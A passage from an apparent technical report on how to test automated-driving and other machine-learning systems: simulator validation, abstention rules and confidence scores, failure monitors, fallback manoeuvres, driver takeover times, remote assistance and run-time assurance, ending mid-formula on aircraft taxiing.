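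Paired tests can't validate a simulator well enough for assessing rare failures, so an assessor has to rely partly on other reasons to expect it to be accurate, such as separate measurements of the brakes and sensors. Confirming that a simulated failure is real is much easier, because a few track runs may be enough to reproduce it.

None of these experiments tested how well a simulator models other road users. The small cars had no traffic around them, and the dummy in Fremont's experiment followed a programmed path.

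### Checking one simulator against another

Comparing simulators costs less than hiring a test track. *SimFusion* (2026) ran 592 scenarios in a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator, recorded whether the two agreed on pass or failure, and trained classifiers to predict when they would agree. A tester could use these predictions to reserve the slower, high-fidelity simulator for scenarios where agreement is doubtful. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as a genuine defect if it occurs in three different simulators.

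That last step is an assumption, which is reasonable if the simulators have unrelated faults, but two test environments can also agree because they share a fault. On the hard course in the table above, the single network failed five times out of five in full simulation and again in the real car with simulated sensors. The two set-ups had different physics but the same artificial images, and both gave the wrong result. Discarding failures that occur in only one simulator may also discard real ones, since that simulator may be the only one that models the relevant hazard accurately.

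### Waymo's reconstructed fatal crashes

Some situations are too dangerous to stage at full speed, so developers use reconstructions of past crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) identified 107 fatal crashes that occurred in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and kept the 72 that met conditions such as a speed limit of 45 mph or less and a usable map. They then replaced the human drivers one at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations.

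| Role of the replaced driver | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the first unexpected move | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Had to respond to it | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The software left three crashes unchanged, and in all three another car hit Waymo's from behind. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), a post for the general public, claimed that the software avoided or mitigated 100% of the others.

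Waymo developed the software, built the simulator and ran the simulations. Staff at an outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing Waymo's identity or the purpose of the work. This blinding protects the reconstructions from bias, but not the simulations. Some modelling choices counted against Waymo. For example, in the simulations the other driver never braked or swerved to avoid the crash, and where the timing of a traffic light was unknown, the team tried several timings and reported the worst result.

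The 52 out of 52 result is less impressive than it looks because many of the original drivers had broken traffic rules or drifted out of their lanes, and software that follows the rules in simulation will avoid repeating those mistakes. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations can't reveal crashes of a kind that only an automated car would cause.

The 39 responses are a better test of the car's reactions, but they depend on a single reconstruction of each crash, usually without the surrounding traffic. The simulated sensors also performed at their average level every time. In Fremont's track tests, the only collision happened after the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A simulator that always uses average performance leaves out such lapses, which may well decide the outcome of a rare emergency. Scanlon and colleagues warn against reading their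 results as a comprehensive estimate of the effect on safety.

The comparison is also weak because the original drivers had all been in a fatal crash. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) uses a stricter benchmark, a model of an attentive and unimpaired human driver. Across 16 conflicts, Waymo's software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, and the model driver removed 84%. This gap is much narrower than the one with the original drivers, and it is subject to the same limits of the reconstructions.

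### Qualifying a virtual test environment

Qualifying a simulator means showing that it is good enough for a stated use. In July 2024, UN negotiators had draft provisions for assessing the credibility of a manufacturer's virtual tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The International Organization for Standardization has since issued ISO/PAS 34506. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, from November 2026, describes it as the first international qualification scheme for simulation environments. ISO/PAS 34506 can support the evidence a manufacturer submits under UN Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

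The scheme assesses how well the simulator performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. In the bus example, evidence of performance might include simulated and measured braking distances on a wet road. Evidence about development might cover how engineers calibrated the tyre model and what they rechecked after changing it. Use matters because evidence that a simulator is accurate on dry roads in daylight does not qualify it for tests in heavy rain at night.

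Assessors still have to decide how much error is acceptable, and this varies from test to test. If the car brakes half a second after the pedestrian appears, a 12% error in braking distance is harmless. If it brakes after a full second, the same error means the simulated car stops 0.8 metres short while the real one hits the pedestrian. Under a fixed tolerance of, say, 15%, the simulator would be accepted in both cases. Assessors would do better to compare the error with the margin by which the car passed the test, and to treat narrow passes as unproven. They also have to judge whether the simulator was validated in conditions similar to those it will be used for, which is hardest for rare scenes.

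### Simulators that are themselves learned

World models learn from recordings what real scenes look like, so they could reduce the sensor errors that caused major problems in the small-car tests. A tester can also use a written description to request a rare scene, such as a pedestrian crossing in the rain at night.

Cui and colleagues warn that a request for this crossing could produce a daytime scene containing only vehicles. When they repeated their experiment with 80 further requests on different routes, 74 ran fully and six only in part. They propose stopping tests once new runs add hardly any valid coverage or new types of failure and the estimated failure rate is precise enough.

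This rule works only if the world model can generate the failures that matter. Suppose the world model and the car's detector were trained on the same fleet's recordings, which contain almost no pedestrians in dark coats on wet asphalt. The detector misses 5% of these pedestrians on real roads. The world model has seen so few that it draws their coats too light, and the detector finds every simulated one. The tester sees no new failures in ten thousand generated encounters and stops. Running more simulations would only increase the tester's confidence in the wrong result. Auditing the generated failures can remove false ones, but it can't reveal failures that the world model never generated.

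Simulation hid a failure in a similar way in the small-car experiment. In the unfamiliar room, the single network failed all three real runs but passed all three simulated ones, probably because the simulated scenery lacked whatever caused the real failures. But engineers built that simulator by hand, so the result doesn't measure how often shared training data hides a failure.

A direct measurement would need recordings of rare scenes that neither the world model nor the detector had used in training, preferably from another company's fleet. Testers would recreate each scene in the world model, run the detector on both the recording and the recreation, and compare how often it missed the pedestrian. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one of every 20 real scenes, 59 independent recordings, a manageable number, would have a 95% chance of including at least one miss.

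## Tests of whether a model recognises when it should abstain

A failure that simulation misses will first occur on the road, where only the doubt protocol can limit the harm. The first half of that protocol is deciding, in each case, whether to use the model's output. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for this decision in 1970. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a wrong answer and 1 for abstaining. If the model's most likely answer is right with probability p, the average penalty for answering is 100 × (1 − p). That is less than 1 only when p exceeds 99%, so the model should answer above 99% and abstain below it.

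*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in general form. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of c, the model should abstain whenever its top probability is at most 1 − c. The value of c may differ from one input to the next. For a car, a needless stop on an empty street does little harm, but one with a truck close behind might carry a penalty of 0.2, which lowers the threshold to 80%.

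Applying the rule requires knowing which side of the threshold each case is on, but not an accurate probability for every case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, with c at 0.2, a model should answer whether it is 88% or 96% confident. With a 99% threshold, applying the rule means distinguishing an error rate of one in 50 from one in 200.

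Chow assumed that the probabilities were known exactly. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues later showed that his rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, calls the rule inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data, which include the scores of every learned model.

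### Answer rate and selective risk

Besides the answer rate (the share of cases a model answers), testers measure how often the answers are wrong:

selective risk = errors among the answered cases ÷ cases answered.

In the following invented example, a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 of them wrong.

| Model's confidence | Scans | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 600 | 3 |
| 90% to 99% | 250 | 10 |
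| 70% to 90% | 100 | 17 |
| Below 70% | 50 | 20 |

If the model answers only when its confidence is at least 99%, the answer rate is 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60% and the selective risk is 3 ÷ 600 = 0.5%. If the threshold is 90%, the answer rate rises to 85% and the selective risk to 13 ÷ 850 = 1.5%. Plotting both values for every threshold gives the curve of risk against answer rate.

With Chow's penalties of 100 for an error and 1 for a referral, the total penalty is 3 × 100 + 400 = 700 at the first threshold and 1,450 at the second. Referring every scan to a radiologist would give a total of 1,000. The three confident errors account for 300 of the 700, and referring more of the less confident scans would not prevent those errors.

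The shape of the curve depends only on how well the scores rank the cases. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%.

### Where the confidence comes from

A classifier produces a probability for each answer, and the simplest confidence score is the highest of these. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that, for example, the model is right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%.

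Good ranking does not guarantee calibration. Suppose a second hospital uses the same model with a different scanner, and the top row of the table now contains 18 errors in 600 scans. The model's confidence on these scans is still at least 99%, but it is right only 97% of the time. With the 99% threshold, the cost rises to 18 × 100 + 400 = 2,200, more than twice the cost of referring every scan.

Engineers can also get a score from an ensemble, by training several copies of a network from different random starting points and measuring how much their outputs disagree. The copies should agree on inputs like those in the training data, because they all learned from that data, and disagree more on other inputs. Monte Carlo dropout imitates this with a single network by running the same input through it several times, with a different random set of neurons switched off each time.

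*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) tested a dropout score on 113,000 simulated driving episodes. Among the tenth of episodes with the lowest uncertainty, 1.01% ended in a collision, a departure from the road or a failure to finish, compared with 14.96% among the tenth with the highest uncertainty. The researchers converted the score into a failure probability using 1,000 training maps and checked it on 10,000 maps held back from training. The average gap between predicted and observed failure rates (the expected calibration error) was 0.014.

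That is a good result for ranking episodes by difficulty, but a weaker one for applying a 99% threshold, because the average gap of 1.4 percentage points is larger than the 1% failure rate the threshold allows. Even the least uncertain tenth of episodes failed slightly more than 1% of the time, so a car that followed Chow's rule with this threshold would abstain in most episodes.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

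Out-of-distribution detectors instead measure how far an input lies from the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) object in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this does not establish whether the model's output is correct, since a model can err on a familiar-looking input and handle an unfamiliar one correctly. They also find the term "out-of-distribution" ambiguous, because there is no clear point at which a gradually altered image leaves the distribution.

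Guérin and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies small photographs. It was right on 93.7% of the original images, 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness and 37.9% after an extreme one. A detector that flagged all the moderately brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every error it prevented. If it also accepted all the originals, it would let through the 6.3% that the network got wrong. In experiments with six detectors and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, they found that excellent detection of unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety. They recommend judging a detector by whether it rejects the model's errors.

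### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns any confidence score into a set of possible answers with a mathematical guarantee. The tester needs n labelled examples that the model did not train on, say 999 camera frames. For each one, the tester computes a score that is high when the model did badly, such as one minus the probability it gave to the correct label. To allow an error rate α, the tester sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as a limit q, where

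k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For α = 1%, k is 990. For each new frame, the software keeps every label whose score is at most q. The car can act on "clear road" if it is the only label left, but should treat the case as doubtful if "pedestrian" also remains.

The set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α if the new frame and the 999 calibration frames are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the thousand is equally likely. The score of the new frame's correct label is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the 990 lowest. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces large sets.

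This probability is an average over all frames and over the random choice of calibration frames. If 1% of frames show a pedestrian in a dark coat, the set can omit the pedestrian in every one of them and the guarantee still holds. The guarantee also does not limit selective risk, the error rate on the frames where the car acts. If the software narrows the answer to one label in 500 of 1,000 frames, and all ten permitted errors fall among those 500, the selective risk is 2%, twice the α that the tester chose.

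A change in the data removes the guarantee. If the calibration frames show daytime streets and the car drives at night, the new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank. If the correct label scores above q in 20% of night frames, the sets miss it in 20% of those frames, and the method gives no warning. Some variants reweight the calibration frames to correct for a shift, much as importance sampling does. But the tester has to know how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and reweighting cannot account for kinds of input that are missing from the calibration frames.

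### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one case in 10,000 is a real doubt case, and a detector catches 95% of these while raising a false alarm on 5% of ordinary cases. In a million cases there are 100 real ones, and the detector catches 95. It also raises 49,995 false alarms on the other 999,900. The share of alarms that are genuine is

95 ÷ (95 + 49,995) = 0.19%,

or about one in 530. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about one in 10,500. A test set in which half the cases are doubtful hides this problem completely, because the same detector would then be right in 95% of its alarms.

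Whether so many false alarms are tolerable depends on their consequences. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, used forecasts of near misses to decide where to search for failures in simulation and found 38% more failures than with an existing failure predictor. A false alarm in simulation wastes some computing time, but on the road it can cause a needless stop in traffic.

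### Predicting driving failures

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) report the most encouraging driving experiment in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They trained networks to steer a simulated car using more than 32,000 images, all recorded in sunshine. They then tested the car in severe conditions such as snow at night, in milder rain, fog and snow, and in sunshine with deliberately faulty versions of the network. The car left the track 265 times in total. They set the monitors' alarm threshold using only sunny laps, so the monitors had no examples of failures to learn from.

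An alarm counted as a success if it came in a window one, two or three seconds before the car left the track. The table gives precision (the share of alarms that were genuine) and then recall (the share of failures caught), averaged over the three windows. SelfOracle and ThirdEye are earlier monitors. SelfOracle is based on how well a second network reconstructs the camera image, and ThirdEye is based on which parts of the image influence the steering.

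| Monitor | Severe conditions | Milder weather | Faulty networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 91% / 90% | 98% / 93% | 96% / 94% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42% / 100% | 91% / 89% | 100% / 92% | 78% / 94% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 22% / 96% | 26% / 83% | 63% / 95% | 37% / 92% |
| SelfOracle | 72% / 95% | 44% / 84% | 65% / 57% | 60% / 79% |
| ThirdEye | 19% / 94% | 12% / 75% | 43% / 95% | 24% / 88% |

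Grewal and colleagues consider five or ten networks more realistic for a car than 50, but with five, more than half of the alarms in severe conditions were false. Recall for the ensemble of 50 fell when warnings had to come earlier, from 100% in the one-second window to 84% in the three-second window. The researchers cite three seconds as enough warning to prevent a failure at 30 mph.

The false-alarm figures are the weakest part of the evidence. They come from one sunny simulation for each of the three groups of tests, which is far too little driving to show a rate as low as one in 10,500. The only task tested was staying in lane.

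General uncertainty scores did less well in later work that included other traffic. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied four networks that turn sensor data directly into a planned path. They counted a plan as a collision if it came within a metre of another road user. For one of the networks, UniAD, dropout reached an AUROC of only 64% on recordings of real driving and 50%, no better than guessing, in a simulator of dangerous situations.

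They did much better with a small network trained to predict collisions from the planner's internal values and its forecasts of where others would move. Its AUROC was 90% to 91% on the recordings. When its alarms triggered the brakes in the simulator, collisions fell from 63.9% of runs to 23.7%, so at least some alarms came early enough to prevent a collision.

False alarms remained a problem. At one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor detected between 34% and 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner. Detecting 71% to 84% meant accepting one false alarm every 30 seconds. Xiong and colleagues say they could not measure a more realistic rate, such as one per hour, because their test recordings lasted only 50 minutes.

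The results also show the base-rate effect. In the simulator, 50.4% of UniAD's plans led to a collision. At the threshold that caught half of these, 95% of alarms were genuine, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 2.7%. On the real recordings, 8.1% of plans led to a collision. With the same false-alarm rate, 62% of alarms would be genuine, and the measured figure was 63%. If one plan in 10,000 led to a collision, 0.2% of alarms would be genuine.

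High uncertainty can also have causes other than danger. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined the 100 most uncertain moments of a simulated driving test. Seven involved a collision and nine more involved other unsafe behaviour, such as stopping for no reason. In 83 of the 100, the car was interacting with other road users, when caution is reasonable. The researchers could see no cause for the uncertainty in the other 17.

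### Medical models that refer cases to clinicians

In medicine, an abstention usually sends the case to a person who can also be wrong, so a low confidence score is not enough reason to refer a scan. If a model gives low confidence scores to a certain kind of scan but is right on 90% of them, and radiologists are right on 85%, referring those scans leads to more wrong diagnoses. The best rule compares the two error rates for each kind of case and accounts for the clinician's time.

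Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) describe a system called CoDoC in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. It uses past cases to find the ranges of a diagnostic model's score in which clinicians were more accurate than the model, and refers new cases in those ranges to clinicians. On data from a British breast-screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models tested.

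These are large gains, but they come from past records. The clinicians had read those scans as part of their normal work, without an algorithm selecting the cases. If a radiologist sees only the scans that are difficult for a model, the mix of cases changes, and the error rate may change too. The learned ranges also depend on the model's scores keeping the same meaning, so a new scanner could make them unreliable, as it did with the threshold in the invented example above.

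### Language models

Language models can abstain in ordinary words, for example by saying that a question lacks necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 data sets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some omit a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The researchers made further examples by deleting the information needed to solve mathematics and science problems. They measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

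Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical ones. Model size made almost no difference, even between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite final answer after expressing uncertainty in their working. A carefully written instruction improved the results but did not solve the problem.

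All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages don't describe current systems. Another language model graded the responses, and it agreed with human judgement in only 88% of a sample. The test measures whether a model abstains on unanswerable questions, but Chow's rule also requires it to abstain on answerable questions that it is too likely to get wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues found that more accurate models were better at abstaining on some data sets and worse on others.

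One explanation for the poor results is how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, so a model trained to score well should never abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, proposes that existing tests state a confidence target t in their instructions, with a matching penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) points for each error. With a target of 99%, a wrong answer loses 99 points. "I don't know" then scores one point lower than a correct answer and an error scores 100 points lower, the same penalties as in the example of Chow's rule.

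This proposal only helps if models have a usable confidence signal, and there is some evidence that they do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, over 1,000 trials, the confidence of Google's Gemma 27B predicted when it would abstain. Without any instruction about a threshold, however, it answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. By Chow's rule, that is sensible only if an error is about 1.6 times as bad as an abstention. Gemma abstained more often when told to use a higher threshold, which suggests that developers can correct part of the problem with little effort.

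*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that exact-match scoring counts a valid answer as an error if its wording is not in the list of reference answers. This makes selective risk look higher than it is, and a model trained on those scores could learn to abstain on questions it would have answered correctly.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a model whose text matches the statistics of its training data must produce false statements at some minimum rate, even if that data contains no errors. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the rate is close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data, which is the Good–Turing estimate. The proof concerns a model that always continues the text plausibly. It doesn't rule out a system that withholds an answer when its confidence is low, though it is sometimes read as proof that the problem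 can't be solved.

### Testing for the unforeseen

Every set of unfamiliar inputs contains only the kinds that its designers thought of or happened to record. Grewal and colleagues chose night, rain, fog and snow. Their ensembles may well have detected all four because these conditions change the whole image, whereas a man carrying a mirror across the road changes only a small part of it.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much knowing the threat in advance helps. They tested 24 combinations of image data, network and monitor against nine threats, including new types of object, blurred images and deliberate attacks. For each threat, they chose the alarm threshold in four ways: using ordinary images alone, or adding images of that threat, the other eight threats, or all nine.

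The thresholds worked best when Dang and colleagues tuned them on ordinary images and the same threat that the monitor later faced. When that threat was unknown, tuning on ordinary images alone worked better than also including the other eight threats. The researchers illustrate a likely reason with one case, in which the varied threats spread the scores so widely that no single threshold suited the new threat. They also found that a popular measure for choosing thresholds led the monitor to abstain on every input in 116 of 864 trials.

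These were small photographs, not road scenes, but the design is useful for any abstention test. Assessors can withhold one type of threat while the developer tunes the monitor, then test on that type alone. This probably gives a better estimate of performance on a real surprise than testing on threats the developer has prepared for, though the assessor still has to think of the threats.

Surprises recorded by a fleet don't have that limitation, but they are too rare to demonstrate a very low failure rate. In the earlier Good–Turing example, a car must fail in no more than one in 8,000 encounters of an unseen type. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 24,000 such encounters without a failure. At one per 125,000 miles, the fleet would have to drive three billion miles to collect them. It could support a weaker claim after about 7.4 million miles, when it would have met about 59 surprises.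 If a monitor catches all 59, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 5%.

### Whether confident errors can be detected at all

Researchers disagree on whether a monitor can detect an error that a model makes confidently on a new kind of input. Those who believe this is possible argue that the model's internal states often contain useful information even when its final output is wrong. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models that try to solve an impossible problem carry internal signs that it is impossible. If so, the models fail because they don't act on these signs by abstaining, which training might fix.

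Xiong and colleagues provide similar evidence for driving. Between 11% and 21% of the collisions they studied involved an object that the planner had not detected. A version of their monitor, which reads only the planner's internal values, still separated these collisions from normal driving with an AUROC of 82% to 89%, about as well as it did for collisions with detected objects.

The opposing argument is that a monitor can use only the information it receives. If a network produces the same internal values for an empty road as for a pedestrian in a dark coat on wet asphalt, any monitor that reads only those values must give both the same score. Using an ensemble doesn't solve this, because networks trained on the same recordings can all miss the same pedestrian and produce the same output. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally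 that in some settings no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably, although it also identifies conditions under which this is possible.

The sceptics can cite Xiong and colleagues too. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 10% of normal cases, for all four planners the monitor caught a smaller share of collisions with undetected objects than of other collisions. In one simulated run, the planner failed to detect a bus directly ahead, the monitor predicted no crash, and the car hit the bus.

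The experiments show that monitors can detect many confident errors, but the sceptics are right that nobody can assume this for a new kind of input. For a minimum requirement, the sceptics have the stronger case, because a developer can't list the inputs on which the model and its monitor both fail. Their argument depends, however, on the monitor having no other source of information, and a second kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner, would provide one.

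## Tests of what the whole system does once it is in doubt

When a car's laser scanner and camera disagree, its detections are in doubt, but an alarm protects people only if the right response follows. The system has to choose a response, perhaps ask a driver or remote helper to step in, carry out a manoeuvre, reach a minimal risk condition and later recover from it. If each of these five steps works in 99% of cases, independently of the others, all five work in about 95% of cases.

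Testing the links separately can miss a failure between them. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) sets out test procedures for the two simplest manoeuvres, stopping straight ahead and stopping within the lane, but does not cover how a car detects that it needs to stop. A car could brake correctly on command in these tests and still fail to stop in real traffic because its system never gives the command.

### Creating doubt on purpose

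In fault injection, testers make a component fail and watch how the system responds. The 2023 version of UN Regulation No. 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires the approval authority to feed false signals into at least one unit to imitate an internal failure. A thorough tester would also vary the timing, because a camera failure on an empty, straight road is much easier to handle than one halfway through a lane change.

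Partial failures are harder to catch than complete ones. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) while dirt on a sensor gradually shortens its view. With a one-second delay and hard braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 53 metres to stop for a stationary object. If the self-check raises an alarm only when the view falls below 40 metres, the car can't stop in time and has no alarm while its view is between 40 and 53 metres. Testers find such gaps by increasing the dirt, spray or noise in small steps, because testing only a clean lens and a covered one would miss them.

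Testers check the edge of the operational design domain (ODD) by driving across it, for example from light rain into heavy rain or past the end of a motorway. A European Commission proposal, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors run their own tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. Foretellix, which sells test software, reports in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* that manufacturers must also explain how they select scenarios that call for a fallback.

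If a car relies on remote help, testers should cut the connection before the car sends a request, while it waits for an answer, and after it has started to act on the answer. The last case is the most difficult, because the car may be halfway into the oncoming lane on a helper's advice.

Systems are tested least on how they respond to several doubts at once. Under Regulation No. 157, approval authorities are not to check the response to multiple simultaneous failures. Some limit is understandable, because ten units can fail in 45 pairs, but testers could at least try the pairs with a common cause. For example, heavy snow can blind the camera and the laser scanner together and reduce the available braking to 2 m/s². If the planned stop assumed 4 m/s², the braking distance doubles.

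### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what can go wrong in the chain:

| Measure | What testers record |
|---|---|
| Missed doubt | Share of doubt situations in which the fallback starts too late or not at all |
| False doubt | Fallbacks per 1,000 hours without adequate cause |
| Time to respond | Seconds from the start of the problem to the first protective action, and to the stop |
| Risk during the manoeuvre | Collisions, near misses and how hard other drivers have to brake |
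| Risk in the final state | Chance of a collision per minute at standstill, multiplied by the minutes until recovery |

Tests should report a high percentile of response times as well as the average, because an average can hide rare long delays. A system that responds in half a second 99 times and in 20 seconds once has an average of 0.7 seconds.

The last two measures could easily go unrecorded once cars are in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering body SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the draft UN rules on automated driving did not require manufacturers to report when a car stops in an unsafe place or when conflicts occur on the way to the stop. Manufacturers would have to report only that the car failed to reach its minimal risk condition.

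### How far the car travels before it stops

Braking at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s takes 20 ÷ 4 = 5 seconds and 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres. Regulation No. 157 makes 4 m/s² the normal upper limit for this kind of stop. It also gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins the stop, except after a severe failure. With one second to detect the problem, the distances add up as follows:

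| Stage | At 20 m/s (72 km/h) | At 36 m/s (130 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem, 1 s | 20 m | 36 m |
| Waiting for the driver, 10 s | 200 m | 361 m |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 50 m | 163 m |
| Total | 270 m | 560 m |

The car covers most of the distance while waiting for the driver. This is manageable for a planned event such as the end of a motorway, which the car can find on its map, and the regulation requires a warning early enough for the car to stop before the event. After a sudden problem, the car has to keep driving for those ten seconds with whatever still works. It may skip the wait if the failure is severe, but the manufacturer declares which failures are severe. Testers should therefore also inject failures that are almost severe enough to qualify.

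### Drivers who take over late

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency (*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2017). When the drivers had been watching the road, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.5. When they had been reading a magazine, they took between 3.2 and 21 seconds, with a median of about 6. At 20 m/s, the slowest driver would have travelled more than half a kilometre before taking control.

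Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found a much shorter average of about 2.7 seconds. Urgency explains part of the difference, since drivers responded faster in more urgent situations. They responded more slowly when holding a phone or tablet. Response times also varied more where the average was longer, so conditions that slightly delay most drivers delay some of them much more.

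Small experiments provide little evidence about the slowest drivers. Even if all 26 drivers had responded within ten seconds, up to 11% of all drivers could still be too slow, with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 are too slow would take about 3,000 drivers without a late response. The choice of drivers also matters. A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers test with a range of likely users, not only engineers, and would encourage them to justify the number of participants.

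A driver who takes over late is a weak fallback because the situation has usually become worse by then. Suppose the driver grabs the wheel after 12 seconds. By then the car has been braking for two seconds and has slowed to 43 km/h in traffic moving at 72 km/h. The driver has to work out why it is braking, what is behind it and whether to speed up again, all at once. The car can check that the driver is looking at the road, and Regulation No. 157 lists gaze as one sign of attention, but a driver who has looked at the road for a second may not have noticed a truck in the mirror.

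A driver may also be unavailable before the car detects it. Under the same regulation, signs of availability can be up to 30 seconds old, a warning may then continue for 15 seconds, and the takeover request lasts at least ten more. A driver who falls asleep could therefore go 55 seconds without the car starting to stop. This delay is harmless if nothing else goes wrong, but if a sensor fails during it, the driver and the automation are both unavailable. Long, monotonous night drives probably make both sleep and sensor failure more likely.

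### Remote helpers when many cars ask at once

A remote helper has the same difficulty understanding an unfamiliar scene, and may have other cars waiting. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervision of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) used simulated drones to study how many vehicles one person can supervise. Simple models estimate this number by dividing the time a vehicle can manage alone by the time each intervention takes. When Cummings and Mitchell also counted the time vehicles spend waiting for attention, the estimate fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators took time to notice that a vehicle needed them.

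Cars differ from drones, but a simple calculation suggests that the problem is worse for a large fleet of cars on the same streets. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every five hours, and each request takes an operator one minute. If the requests arrive independently, eight operators can answer all but about 2% of them immediately.

If the traffic lights went out across a district, as they did in the San Francisco blackout, and 300 cars sent requests in the same minute, the same eight operators would need more than 37 minutes to answer them all. To start on every request within a minute, the company would need 150 operators, most of whom would be idle on an ordinary day.

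An average response time measured on ordinary days therefore can't show that remote help is a sound fallback. Testers could replay a burst of requests through the real control room, with real operators, and measure the longest wait. They should also check what the cars do during the wait, because 300 cars that each stop safely in their lanes could together block a fire engine.

The UN working group on automated driving listed remote assistance among the topics for future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

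### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers have a method, called run-time assurance, that doesn't depend on a person responding. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a simple monitor that sits between the main controller and the machine and intervenes when the machine is about to leave a safe set of states. In the version called Simplex, the monitor switches control to a backup. *GURU* (2026) traces this design from a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha to its use in flight control and spacecraft.

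The idea doesn't require a learned component. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits.

Taxiing shows how this works with a learned component. Suppose a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline using a camera image, and that estimate guides the steering. The main hazard is a runway excursion, in which the aircraft veers off the runway or overshoots its end. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) lists avoiding this as one of the main safety goals for autonomous taxiing. Engineers have already built such systems. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites work by Cofer and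 colleagues on run-time assurance for learned taxiing, and their flight test of a collision-avoidance network protected in the same way.

In an invented version, the aircraft taxis at 10 m/s and must stay within 15 metres of the centreline. The backup controller only brakes in a straight line, at 2 m/s². Switching takes half a second, so the aircraft travels 5 + 25 = 30 metres before it stops. If it points away from the centreline at an angle θ, it drifts sideways by 30 × sin θ during that time. With one metre allowed for error in measuring the position, the monitor must switch as soon as

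distance from centreline + 30 × sin θ + 1 ≥ 15.

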